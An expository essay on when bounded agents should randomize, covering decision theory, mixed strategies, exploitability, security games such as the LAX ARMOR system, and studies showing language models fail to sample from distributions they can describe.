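# When bounded AI agents should randomize their decisions, and when randomness can be exploited

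## The argument that randomizing never helps, and what it assumes

An agent randomizes when it lets chance decide what it does, as when a traveller tosses a coin at a fork in the road or a poker program bluffs at random on one weak hand in ten. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the facts, have long been suspicious of randomizing because a short proof shows that a lone agent cannot gain by it. Researchers in game theory, machine learning and computer science still use chance. This can be consistent with the proof, which holds only under certain conditions. A *bounded agent*, one with limited computing time, memory, information or access to random bits, often fails to meet them.

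An agent chooses an *action*. The *state* of the world is everything that affects the result but is outside the agent's control, such as whether a police car is behind the hedge. The action and state together determine an outcome, and the *utility* is a number that measures how good that outcome is for the agent. A *prior* is the probability the agent assigns to each state before it acts. A pure choice is a single action, while a mixed choice is a probability distribution over several actions, from which the agent draws one. When the agent makes a series of decisions, the same terms apply to whole plans. A *pure strategy* specifies an action for every situation without using chance, and a *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over pure strategies, from which the agent draws one.

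An agent can get randomness from a physical source, such as thermal noise or a quantum measurement, or from a *pseudorandom generator*. The generator is a deterministic procedure that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence, which a limited observer cannot tell from chance. Either kind of source may be private to the agent or shared with others who see the same outcomes. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, a philosophical paper on when randomizing is rational, points out that the properties a source needs depend on the task. Fooling an adversary requires unpredictability, while assigning patients to treatments requires outcomes uncorrelated with the patients' traits. The proof assumes that the agent has a perfect coin of any bias and that using it takes no resources, so these differences don't affect it.

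### The proof

Write U(a, s) for the utility of action a in state s, and p(s) for the prior probability of s. The expected utility of a is then

EU(a) = Σₛ p(s) U(a, s).

A mixed choice δ takes each action a with probability δ(a). Its expected utility is

EU(δ) = Σₛ p(s) Σₐ δ(a) U(a, s) = Σₐ δ(a) EU(a).

The last step only changes the order of summation. The result is linear in the probabilities δ(a), because it is an average of the values EU(a) weighted by those probabilities. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so some pure action does at least as well as the mixture. The mixture matches the best pure action only if every action it assigns positive probability is also a best action.

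Icard also generalizes the point. Let V(δ) be any way of valuing choices, and call V convex if V(rδ₁ + (1 − r)δ₂) ≤ rV(δ₁) + (1 − r)V(δ₂) for any two choices and any r between 0 and 1. Under a convex V, a mixture is never valued more highly than the best choice in it. Anyone who wants to show that randomizing strictly helps must therefore justify valuing choices by a non-convex V.

In Icard's example, a driver at an empty intersection decides whether to stop. Stopping loses the driver 1.1 in time, fuel and brake wear. Driving through risks a ticket of 20, and the driver puts the chance of a watching patrol officer at 0.1, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2. A driver who skips the stop with probability q therefore expects to lose 1.1 + 0.9q. Deciding by a fair coin gives an expected loss of 1.55, while always stopping (q = 0) gives the minimum, 1.1. If the chance of a patrol were 0.055,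 both options and every mixture of them would have an expected loss of 1.1, so randomizing would neither help nor hurt.

### How far people have pressed it

The statistician Lindley used this result to argue against selecting samples at random, according to *In Defense of Randomization*, which disagrees with him. The physicist E. T. Jaynes more bluntly titled a section of *Probability Theory* (1995, published 2003) "The Folly of Randomization". Icard quotes the book's best-known sentence on the subject, where Jaynes claims that every method relying on chance has a deterministic alternative that "yields better results from the same data, but requires more thinking". The proof shows only that some deterministic method is at least as good, and it doesn't account for the effort of thinking.

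Yudkowsky (2008), in *Worse Than Random*, argued the same for algorithms, claiming that "randomness hath no power". Suppose a lock takes four numbers, each from a set of 20, which makes 160,000 combinations. A program that keeps entering 0-0-0-0 will almost certainly never open it, while one that enters a new random combination each time will need 160,000 tries on average. Random entry does better only because the programmer knows that a combination that failed once will fail again. A program that uses this knowledge directly, by trying the combinations in order, needs about 80,000 tries on average and never more than 160,000. Yudkowsky argues more generally that noise improves an algorithm only if some step was doing worse than random, and that anyone who can identify that step can usually replace it with something better than noise. He allows exceptions for adversaries, since randomness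 can make their intelligence less useful, and for cases where using all one's knowledge would take more computation than it saves.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, is pursuing something close to Jaynes's dictum. It wants to estimate how often a neural network produces catastrophic outputs without running the network on random inputs and counting. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a toy case in which an alarm sounds only if three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. Plain sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately and multiply the results, which still requires random samples, but only about three million in all. For the general case, ARC conjectures only that a method based on structure can match sampling for the same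 computing time, though it expects to do much better where a network has plenty of structure. By late 2025, it had a proof sketch and an empirical demonstration for networks with random weights, but its work on trained networks was incomplete and covered only a narrow two-layer case, so it remains an open question whether the approach works in general.

The standard theory of maximizing expected utility goes back to L. J. Savage, who did not accept that randomizing never helps. *Randomization in a Bayesian Perspective* (2012) opens with Savage's 1961 remark that the theory, applied "naively", makes randomization worthless for statistics, and that this "is not right". In 1962 Savage suggested that the "need for randomization presumably lies in the imperfection of actual people", and perhaps also in the fact that an investigation usually concerns more than one person.

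### What the proof takes for granted

Savage's "imperfection" covers several things, and each corresponds to a piece of the formula.

The formula starts from p(s), so the agent needs a prior worth using. Icard imagines a trial with four participants, two of whom share the only trait that could affect the outcome. An experimenter who knows this puts one of those two in each group. Splitting the four into pairs at random would put both in the same group one time in three and spoil the comparison. But real experimenters seldom know which traits matter, and the case for random assignment is that in large groups it tends to balance even the traits nobody thought of. *The Power of Noise* (2014), an essay replying to Yudkowsky, accepts the proof but argues that if the designer does not know the distribution of inputs, randomizing smooths out structure that the designer did not foresee. The proof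 still applies if the agent adopts any prior, however rough, but the recommended action is then best only relative to that prior, which the agent may have little reason to trust.

Someone must also do the sum. As Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, observe, the probabilities, the utilities and the best action can each be hard to compute. In their example an agent without a computer must say whether a given number is prime. A right answer earns $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing earns $1. One of the two answers is certainly correct, and the agent cannot tell which. Halpern and colleagues model such agents in two ways, by charging them for computation or by capping it. Lack of time is no argument for a coin by itself: guessing on a fair toss is worth 0 on average here, less than the dollar for passing. What the agent loses is the assurance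 that it can find the best pure action. (Whether random bits make the computing itself cheaper is a separate question.)

The agent then has to carry out the plan it has found, which takes memory when the plan covers a series of decisions. If the agent has full memory and a finite set of possible inputs, any randomized behaviour is equivalent, by Kuhn's theorem, to a mixture of deterministic plans, so the best plan in the mixture does at least as well as the randomized behaviour. A forgetful agent cannot follow all of those plans, so randomizing may give it useful behaviour that no deterministic plan it can follow provides.

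The proof also assumes that the prior p(s) is the same whichever δ the agent picks, meaning that the world does not respond to how the agent chooses. An opponent who studies the agent's habits violates this assumption, and a trading partner can too. In a case from *The Power of Noise*, a seller values an item at $800, and a buyer values it at $1,000 but has only $500, so no ordinary sale is possible. If the buyer pays $450 for a half chance of receiving the item, each gains $50 on average. The seller would do better still by taking the $450 and never handing over the item, and by the proof's reasoning this would be the right choice if the payment were fixed. But the buyer pays only because of the half chance. Icard's condition is that the choice must not *cause* the state. A predictor who merely anticipates the agent's inclinations satisfies this condition but raises different difficulties.

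Finally, U has to be the right utility. Suppose a program picks among ten answers by a score. Nine are sound, and each scores 9 and is worth 9. The tenth exploits a flaw in the scoring, so it scores 10 but is worth nothing. A program that maximizes the score gets an answer worth 0, while one that picks at random gets 8.1 on average. The proof still holds for true worth, since any sound answer is worth more than the random average, but the first program maximizes the score instead.

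### Icard's two reasons

Icard reduces the case for randomizing to two reasons. The first applies to agents that lack priors or time. If the agent can think no further, and the option that looks best involves randomizing, it should take that option. Icard calls this "banal but unassailable". A footballer taking a penalty can beat the goalkeeper half the time by choosing a side at random, and has no time to work out a plan that would reliably do better. The argument holds even if longer thought might have led to a non-random choice, because the agent has no time left for it.

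The second reason to randomize is finite memory, and it applies even if deliberation takes no time or effort. A designer with unlimited time, building an agent with little memory, would sometimes make it choose at random. This is a better reply to Jaynes than the first reason, under which randomizing is a stopgap for thinking, much as the dictum says. Thinking at the moment of choice cannot restore information that the agent had no room to store.

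The two reasons do not cover cases in which the state depends causally on the agent's choice. Icard excludes these cases at the outset because randomization "trivially becomes beneficial" in many of them. But they include most cases with a real opponent, where the benefit of randomizing depends heavily on what the opponent can find out.

### What an opponent may know

An agent's *odds* are the probabilities it uses, and the *draw* is the outcome its chance device produces. An opponent may know neither, only the odds, or both. For example, suppose an agent plays rock-paper-scissors, choosing rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, and scores 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie.

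If the opponent knows neither odds nor draw and cannot anticipate the agent in some other way, the proof applies as it stands. An agent that thinks rock even slightly likelier than the other two moves should simply play paper. An opponent who knows the odds will play paper too, win half the rounds and lose a fifth, and the agent averages −0.3. Against such an opponent a choice is worth only what the most damaging reply leaves of it:

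V(δ) = minₛ Σₐ δ(a) U(a, s).

Every pure choice has a value of −1 by this measure, and choosing with equal odds has a value of 0, the best available. V is not convex, so the proof no longer applies. An opponent who knows the draw as well as the odds wins every round, whatever the odds are.

Yudkowsky's *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008) explains a theorem that seems to favour randomizing by distinguishing between knowing a program's odds and knowing its actual random choices. The algorithm combines yes-or-no predictions from n experts. Each expert starts with weight 1, which is halved after every mistake the expert makes. If the best expert makes m mistakes, a program that always chooses the answer with more total weight makes at most 2.41(m + log₂ n) mistakes. A program that chooses each answer with probability proportional to its weight makes at most 1.39m + 2 ln n in expectation.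 With 16 experts and m = 10, the limits are about 34 and 19. Both are worst-case limits, and Yudkowsky argues that the worst cases differ because the environment can foresee the first program's predictions exactly, but only the odds of the second's. If the environment also had the random string, the better limit would fail. Yudkowsky predicts that on ordinary problems, where nothing in the environment has access to the program, the deterministic version should do better, provided some of the experts beat chance. *The Power of Noise* replies that opponents who can outguess an agent are common enough, since anyone who is better at rock-paper-scissors is one.

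The importance of the random source also depends on whether there is an opponent. A programmer whose search moves to neighbouring solutions with probabilities of 80, 10, 9 and 1% will adjust those figures when the search goes badly. *Worse Than Random* remarks that nobody looks for better noise in such cases, because a decent pseudorandom generator works as well as a thermal one. Against an opponent who might reconstruct the seed, however, the quality and secrecy of the source matter a great deal.

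### Sampling temperature

In a language model the odds come from a formula with one adjustable number. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a score zᵢ for every candidate token i. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

T is the *sampling temperature*. For three candidates with scores 2, 1 and 0, it works out as follows (rounding keeps some rows from adding up to exactly 1):

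| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The ratio between two candidates' probabilities is exp((zᵢ − zⱼ)/T), so a token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely at temperature 1, 7.4 times at 0.5 and 1.6 times at 2. Higher temperatures spread the probabilities more evenly. As T falls towards zero, the top-scoring token's probability approaches 1. In the limit, the most likely token is always chosen, which is called *greedy decoding* or temperature zero.

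The scores express how likely each token is under the model, and the most likely next token may not lead to the most useful text. The linearity proof would justify greedy decoding every time only if the scores were utilities. Temperature also affects what an outsider can predict. When T is above zero, anyone with the model, the prompt and the value of T can compute each token's probability, but they also need the generator's random numbers to know which token will be drawn. At temperature zero, they can predict the token from the model and the prompt alone.

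## Mixed strategies against an opponent

A footballer is about to take a penalty, and the goalkeeper has to choose a side before the ball moves. The kicker's chance of scoring depends on both choices, with left and right meaning the same side of the goal for both players:

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick left | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Kick right | 0.8 | 0.6 |

This is a *zero-sum* game because one player's gain is the other's loss. A kicker who always shoots left is guaranteed only 0.5, because a keeper who expects it will dive left. Always shooting right guarantees 0.6, the most that a pure choice can.

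Now suppose the kicker shoots left with probability p. If the keeper dives left, the chance of scoring is 0.5p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.3p. If the keeper dives right, it is 0.9p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.3p. As p rises, the first chance falls and the second rises, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at p = 1/3. The kicker then scores 70% of the time whichever way the keeper dives.

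The keeper can do the same sum from the other side. Diving left with probability q leaves a left kick with a chance of 0.9 − 0.4q and a right kick with 0.6 + 0.2q. These meet at q = 1/2, where both are again 0.7. Without mixing there would be a gap, since the kicker can guarantee only 0.6 and the keeper's best fixed dive, to the left, concedes 0.8. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that mixing closes this gap in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. In symbols, his *minimax theorem* states that

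max over σ of (min over b of U(σ, b)) = min over τ of (max over a of U(a, τ)),

where U is the first player's expected payoff, a and b are the two players' pure strategies, and σ and τ are their mixed strategies. The common number is the *value* of the game, and a strategy that guarantees it is a *maximin* strategy. The pair of mixtures is also a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone.

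Finding a maximin strategy takes fairly little computation for a bounded agent that knows the payoffs. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) describes the problem as a linear program, in which the agent chooses probabilities to maximize a value v that cannot exceed its expected payoff against any single reply. Computers solve such programs in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the payoff table. Nobody has a comparably fast method for finding a Nash equilibrium in two-player games that are not zero-sum, and hardness results suggest that none exists.

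The kicker loses nothing by revealing the odds. A keeper who knows that one kick in three goes left still concedes with probability 0.7, whichever way the keeper dives. But a keeper who knows the draw itself, perhaps from the angle of the run-up, can hold left kicks to 0.5 and right kicks to 0.6. The kicker then averages about 0.57, which is worse than the 0.6 from always shooting right. Poker players call such a giveaway a tell, and Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, notes that a randomizing device does no good against someone who can read a tell.

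### Exploitability

An agent's *exploitability* is how much more a best-responding opponent gets against it than against equilibrium play. For a kicker who shoots left with probability p, it is 0.3 × |p − 1/3|. Always shooting left has an exploitability of 0.2, and always shooting right has 0.1. Deciding by a fair coin is still exploitable, but only by 0.05.

Exploitability is calculated for an opponent who knows the agent's probabilities and replies perfectly, so it can far exceed what any actual opponent gains. It also depends only on those probabilities, so it doesn't account for patterns in the order of the agent's choices. A penalty kicker who keeps repeating left, right, right has exactly the recommended frequencies, but a goalkeeper who spots the cycle can predict every kick. Safe repeated play therefore needs a fresh random draw each time, and a long game uses many random bits.

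### The opponent's payoffs set the odds

The figure of one third came from making the keeper's two dives equally good. In a zero-sum game it is easy to miss what this implies, because each player's payoffs mirror the other's. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, uses a game that separates them, taken from an experiment by the economists Goeree and Holt, to test how language models choose. It is a version of matching pennies. Row wants to match Column's choice, Column wants to avoid a match, and one of Row's prizes carries a multiplier k. Each cell gives Row's prize first, in units of a base prize u:

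| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Let Row play Top with probability p. Column gets p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p from Left and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from Right. If one were better, Column would always choose it and Row would want to change in response, so in equilibrium the two payoffs are equal and p = 1/2. Let Column play Left with probability q. Row gets kq + (1 − q) from Top and q + 2(1 − q) from Bottom, and these are equal when q = 1/k.

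Row's equilibrium strategy does not depend on k, Row's top prize. If k rises from 2 to 8, Row should still play Top half the time, while Column, whose own prizes have not changed, should play Left one eighth of the time instead of half. But when k was 8 in Goeree and Holt's experiment, 96% of subjects in the role of Row chose Top. A Column player who knew this could play Right every time and average 1.96, compared with 1.5 in equilibrium.

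The kicker's guarantee does not hold in this game, which is not zero-sum. With k = 8, Row expects 1.875 in equilibrium. But if Column plays Right every time, Row's even mixture earns only 1.5. Column loses nothing by doing this, because it gets 1.5 against that mixture whether it plays Left or Right. Row could guarantee 1.875 by playing Top with probability 1/8, but that is not an equilibrium strategy. Column's best reply would be Left, and Row would then do better by playing Top every time and collecting 8. In a zero-sum game, the cautious strategy and the equilibrium strategy coincide, because the opponent can lower the agent's payoff only by raising its own, and in equilibrium it cannot do that by changing its strategy.

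Outside zero-sum games, caution can be wasteful. Suppose two friends want to meet but have forgotten which of two cafés they agreed on. Each can guarantee a one-half chance of meeting by tossing a coin. But if both do so, they miss each other half the time, whereas they would always meet if they shared a habit of going to the nearer café. Each friend's best choice depends on what the other does. *Justifying optimal play via consistency* (Brandl and Brandt, 2019) points out that in zero-sum games, any maximin strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any maximin strategy of the other, so the players don't need to coordinate.

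### Why mix, if mixing gains nothing?

Suppose the keeper dives left half the time. The kicker then scores 0.7 with either shot or any mixture of the two, so the one-in-three mixture does no better than always shooting right. The proof against randomizing allows for this tie. Gibbard, in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, finds it strange that standard theory calls a mixed strategy rational when any move in the mixture would be just as rational.

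In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) argue that a player should treat the opponent like any other uncertainty, assign probabilities to what the opponent will do, and pick the best reply. On this view, many of game theory's usual distinctions, including the one between zero-sum and other games, look unimportant. By the same reasoning, a kicker who thinks there is a 51% chance that the goalkeeper will dive left should shoot right every time, for a 0.702 chance of scoring instead of 0.7.

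The game theorist John Harsanyi replied in the same journal, in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), that this throws away valuable information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. The objection has force against arbitrary beliefs. Icard describes a keeper who expects a kick to the right because the last three went there, then suspects that the kicker has foreseen this and will switch, then worries that the kicker has foreseen that as well. Any definite prediction defeats itself if the other side can follow the reasoning. But Harsanyi's point concerns what the kicker should believe. A kicker who accepts it and thinks the keeper is equally likely to dive either way still expects to do equally well on either side, and so has no reason to randomize.

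Harsanyi's *purification theorem* deals with the tie differently. Real players never have exactly the payoffs in the table, because they have moods and small private preferences, and these can replace the coin toss. Zollman illustrates this with ordinary matching pennies, in which Ann wins 1 from Bob if their coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Each player also gets a bonus of εδ for playing heads, where ε is a small number known to both and each player's δ is a private number drawn uniformly from between −1 and 2. If ε = 0.1, then in equilibrium Ann plays heads when her δ is above about 0.46, which happens 51% of the time, and Bob plays heads when his is above about 0.53, which happens 49% of the time. Each strictly prefers the chosen side, except exactly at the threshold, but the other player cannot see δ, so the choice looks like a coin toss. As ε shrinks towards zero, both frequencies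 approach one half, the equilibrium of the original game. The result holds for most games of interest and for many distributions of the private bonuses.

This explains why mixed equilibria can describe players who never randomize. But it also suggests that a player with private information doesn't need to randomize. Richard Bellman and David Blackwell had found the same in poker in 1949. In Zollman's simplified version of their game, each player puts in $1. The responder's card, a number between 0 and 1, lies face up, and the bettor holds a hidden card drawn uniformly from the same range. The bettor can check or bet $2, and the responder can call (match the bet) or fold. If the responder's card is 0.5, the bettor should bet on every higher card and bluff on half of the lower ones. A third of all bets are then bluffs, which makes calling and folding equally good for the responder. The bettor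 doesn't need to choose the bluffs at random. Bluffing on every card below 0.25 and checking from 0.25 to 0.5 has the same effect, even if the responder knows the rule, because the bettor's card stays hidden.

A program does not always have private information that makes its choices hard to predict. If it faces the same inputs each time and its opponent has a copy of its code, it needs another source of unpredictability.

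A more radical reading treats the mixture as a belief, with no randomizing at all. The kicker's "one third" then describes the keeper's uncertainty about a kicker who may have already decided. Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed in 1995, as Brandl and Brandt report, that if two players know each other's beliefs and know each other to be rational, those beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. This makes sense of equilibrium without requiring anyone to randomize, but it gives the kicker no guidance on where to shoot.

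For an agent that has to act, the most useful reply treats mixing as insurance against a cleverer opponent. Suppose the kicker thinks the keeper will probably dive at random, half the time each way, but allows a probability t that the keeper has worked out the kicker's odds and will choose the best dive against them. The kicker's chance of scoring is then

0.7 − 0.3t × |p − 1/3|.

For any t above zero, this has a single maximum at p = 1/3, so even the slightest chance of being found out breaks the tie in favour of the equilibrium mixture. Reny and Robson (2004) build a general theory on this idea in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*. They give each player a private estimate of the chance that the opponent will find out the player's mixed strategy. In equilibria of this richer game, nearly every kind of player strictly prefers its own strategy to any other. They show that, in almost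 all two-person games, such equilibria approximate the ordinary mixed equilibria. Concealment and private information therefore both help explain mixed equilibria.

An opponent can discover an agent's strategy by learning from its play. Poker players say that stronger players are always a step ahead, and Zollman suggests that learning explains much of this, because a player who adapts faster will seem to know what the slower one is about to do. The professional Annie Duke faced such an opponent in Erik Seidel, who knew her game well and adjusted to each change before she could make the next. She switched to a strategy chosen to limit her worst loss, and won. One match is weak evidence in a game with so much luck, but her reasoning was sound. An agent that expects its opponent to predict it better than it can predict the opponent should stop competing on prediction and limit its worst loss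 instead.

The main question is whether an agent should expect this. Brandl and Brandt quote the economist Michael Bacharach, who complained that the classical case for maximin has a player pretend, without good reason, that the opponent moves second and sees everything. Their own argument avoids this pretence and rests on three conditions. First, only payoffs matter, so duplicating an action under a new name changes nothing important. Second, if the same pair of strategies is right in two games, it is also right when a coin toss decides which of the two is played. Third, no player chooses an action if another action does better whatever the opponent does. A player who meets these conditions, and assumes that the opponent does too, must play maximin. But the argument assumes from the start that the right strategy depends only on the payoff table. Kadane and Larkey would deny this, since they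 think it also depends on who the opponent is.

### Playing safe and playing to win

Suppose the kicker has watched this keeper and believes that 60% of the dives go left. Always shooting right would then score 0.72, while the safe mixture scores 0.7 against any pattern of dives. But a keeper who notices that every shot goes right will dive right and hold the kicker to 0.6. If the chance of that is t, always shooting right is worth 0.72(1 − t) + 0.6t, which is more than 0.7 only when t is below one in six.

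The kicker can also move only some of the left kicks to the right. Every reduction in the share of left kicks adds five times as much exploitability as expected gain, so a kicker who will accept an exploitability of 0.03 can shoot left 23% of the time instead of 33% and gain 0.006. That gain is too small to justify the risk, and the 60% is only an estimate. A keeper who has dived left on 60 of 100 penalties might well have been choosing by a fair coin toss, or might have been diving left more often to lure the kicker into shooting right.

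In other games the trade-off is much more favorable. Against someone who always plays scissors in rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with equal odds yields an average payoff of 0 per round, while always playing rock yields 1. Conitzer mentions such a player as the exception to the rule that announcing equal odds does no harm.

Safe play still gains when the opponent does something that is bad against the equilibrium mixture, but not when the opponent only puts the wrong odds on sensible actions, as the keeper above does. If a keeper freezes in the middle of the goal, a shot to either side scores with probability 0.95, so the safe kicker gets 0.25 more than the value of the game without taking any risk. The kicker can then risk some of that surplus. If it shoots right on the next two penalties and the keeper guesses both correctly, the expected scores are 0.95, 0.6 and 0.6, which still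 average more than 0.7. An agent that risks only what its opponent's mistakes have already given it can probe for weakness and keep its overall guarantee.

### Committing to the odds

So far the keeper's knowledge of the odds has been a danger to guard against. Outside zero-sum games, an agent may want its opponent to know them. In a *Stackelberg game*, named after an economist who studied a firm that fixes its output before its rival does, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees the commitment before choosing a reply. Conitzer gives an example, with the leader's payoff first:

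| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, the leader plays Up, which is better against either reply, the follower plays Left, and each gets 1. A leader who can commit to Down makes Right the follower's best reply and gets 2. The leader can do better still by committing to odds and revealing them, but hiding which action is drawn until the follower has replied. If the leader plays Down 51% of the time and Up 49%, the follower still prefers Right, and the leader averages 2.49, close to the limit of 2.5. If the leader instead tossed a coin to decide which fixed action to commit to, the follower would see the result before replying, and the leader would never get more than 2.

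With the best mixed commitment, the leader does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game, apart from some complications over ties. The leader can always commit to its own part of that equilibrium, to which the follower's part is already a best reply. In zero-sum games, the leader does equally well either way, by the minimax theorem. Committing to a pure strategy can leave the leader worse off than moving simultaneously, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a follower who sees the leader commit to rock will play paper and win.

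A guard can watch one of two gates. An attacker who finds the main gate unguarded does 3 units of damage and gains 3. At an unguarded side gate, the attacker does 1 unit of damage and gains 1. An attacker who meets the guard loses 1 and does no damage. If the guard always stands at the main gate, the attacker goes to the side gate and the damage is 1. If the guard tosses a fair coin each morning, the attacker prefers the main gate and the expected damage is 1.5, so randomizing with the wrong odds can be worse than not randomizing. If the guard takes the main gate with probability x, the attacker's expected gain is 3 − 4x at the main gate and 2x − 1 at the side gate, which are equal at x = 2/3. When x is just above 2/3, the attacker chooses the side gate and the expected damage is about 0.67, the lowest the guard can achieve.

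If the attacker's loss on meeting the guard rises to 2, any x between 0.6 and 0.67 gives the attacker an expected loss at both gates, so a sensible attacker won't attack. Posting the guard permanently at either gate would not deter the attacker.

The guard must keep to the odds, however. In the first version the attacker ends up at the side gate, and a guard who knows this will be tempted to stand there every day, which would soon send the attacker back to the main gate. The attacker must also be able to learn the odds, which may take weeks of watching or use other resources. The guard doesn't need to know whether anyone is watching, because the equilibrium odds would also be two thirds if both sides chose at the same moment. Conitzer reports that in a broad class of such *security games*, under a mild condition, the best odds to commit to are also equilibrium odds when the attacker has seen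 nothing.

Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that the leader's best commitment is easy to compute when there is only one kind of follower. For each possible reply, a linear program finds the leader's best odds among those that make that reply optimal for the follower, and the leader picks the best result. When there are several kinds of follower and the leader can't tell which one it will face, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in all cases.

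The police at Los Angeles International Airport faced that harder version. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program they began using in August 2007 to place vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and that November to assign dog patrols to its eight terminals. In ARMOR's game, the police are the leader and the followers are several types of attacker. Each type has a probability and a table of payoffs, which depend on the damage an attack would do and on the chance of catching the attacker, which falls when traffic is heavy. The game is not zero-sum, because even a captured attacker may gain from the publicity. For the dog patrols, the police could choose among as many as 784 deployments. ARMOR's solver handled four types of attacker within 80 seconds, while an older method had not finished with three after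 20 minutes.

ARMOR computes the odds of each possible deployment and then draws one at random. If there are two checkpoints to place on three roads, and the third road matters little, it might give the first two roads together a 70% chance and each of the other pairs 15%. Officers can overrule the program when they have intelligence about a particular road, though each intervention changes the odds. If they forbid the third road in this example, only one pair remains and the schedule becomes fully predictable. ARMOR warns officers when they rule out a likely deployment or force an unlikely one, but they make the final decision.

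Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's weighted odds with equal odds and found that weighting did much better. On one Friday, three dog units with weighted odds scored 1.37 for the police, while six units with equal odds scored −1.47. These scores depend on payoffs the designers entered, so they show the benefit of weighting only if those payoffs are about right. The evidence from the airport itself is weaker. Officers said they had previously alternated checkpoints, a pattern an observer could have learned. They made several arrests at checkpoints ARMOR had scheduled, typically of people bringing weapons in by car, but without comparable figures for the old schedule, nobody can tell how many of those arrests were due to the new one.

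## Whether language models can carry out a mixed strategy

At Los Angeles airport, a program calculated probabilities and then drew a schedule from them. A language model that acts as an agent often has to do both jobs itself, choosing the right probabilities and then making choices that follow them. It may calculate that a kicker should shoot left one time in three and still shoot right every time. It may also follow any probabilities that a user states but choose the wrong ones on its own. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found both failures, and they suggest that the first is much easier to fix.

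### Following stated odds

The simplest test gives the model the odds and has no opponent. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, in 100 separate calls for each value of p. When p was 45%, the model answered "1" in 2% of the calls. It almost always answered "0" when p was below one half and "1" when p was above. Seven other models showed the same pattern. The pattern also appeared in a more realistic task, where a fragment of genetic code matched two genes equally well and the model had to assign it to one of them. Five models correctly reasoned that they should choose gene A 40% of the time, but then almost never chose it.

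Foster repeated the test in November 2026 with newer models and tighter controls. Three are free to download (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three are commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash), though none is its maker's strongest. Each prompt offered two letters and gave one of them a probability, chosen from nine values between 1% and 99%. Twelve versions of each prompt rotated the letters and their order, so that a preference for a particular letter or for whichever was listed first would cancel out on average.

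When the six models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they chose the less likely letter in a total of 52 of 14,400 replies. Following the stated odds would have produced about 2,500 such choices. Averaged over the nine probabilities, each model's frequencies were off by 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points. An agent that always chose the likelier letter, and split its choices evenly when the odds were even, would be off by 15.4.

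Always choosing the likelier option is the best way to guess a hidden card, but it is a poor way to guard a building because an intruder can predict it. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told three Gemini models to inspect one of four servers, each with equal probability, so that an attacker could not exploit them. An attacker who knows how often each server is inspected will target the one inspected least. This attack succeeds 75% of the time when the probabilities are equal, but it would have succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time against the models' actual choices over 1,024 calls.

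Models do no better on a wider range of distributions. Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UNPREDICTABENCH*, collected 448 problems that each ask for one random outcome, such as the number of faulty parts in a batch, the output of a short program or a shuffled list. They gave each problem to a model 100 times and compared its answers with the true distribution. The test was lenient, failing a model only if a correct sampler would be that far off less than once in 10,000 tries. An ordinary random number generator passes on every problem. The best model, Nemotron-3 Super, passed on 33%, GPT-5.4 on 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 5%. A Qwen model with only two billion parameters passed on 18%, more than GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a lack of size does not explain the low scores.

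### Why sampled tokens can give a predictable choice

All of these models draw their tokens at random, and the sampler works properly, but their choices are regular because the softmax formula turns their scores into probabilities that make one answer almost certain. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. On some tasks of this kind, the top two answers had scores more than 14 points apart. At temperature 1, a gap of 14 makes the leading answer about 1.2 million times as likely as the next. At 2, the highest temperature the provider allows, it is still about 1,100 times as likely. Odds of 70 to 30 would need a temperature near 17, which would turn the rest of any longer reply into gibberish.

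GPT-4o can still state the right odds. When Jang and colleagues asked it for the whole distribution instead of one draw, it gave 70% and 30%. They measured errors by *total variation distance*, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Across five tasks, eight prompts that asked for a single draw had average errors between 0.43 and 0.52, even though some named the bias or told the model to follow a sampling algorithm step by step. Two prompts that asked for the whole distribution had errors of 0.03. The algorithm didn't help because it needs a random number, and the model can't supply one. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, the model chose 42 in 78% of calls, and when told to avoid 42, it chose 37 in 52%.

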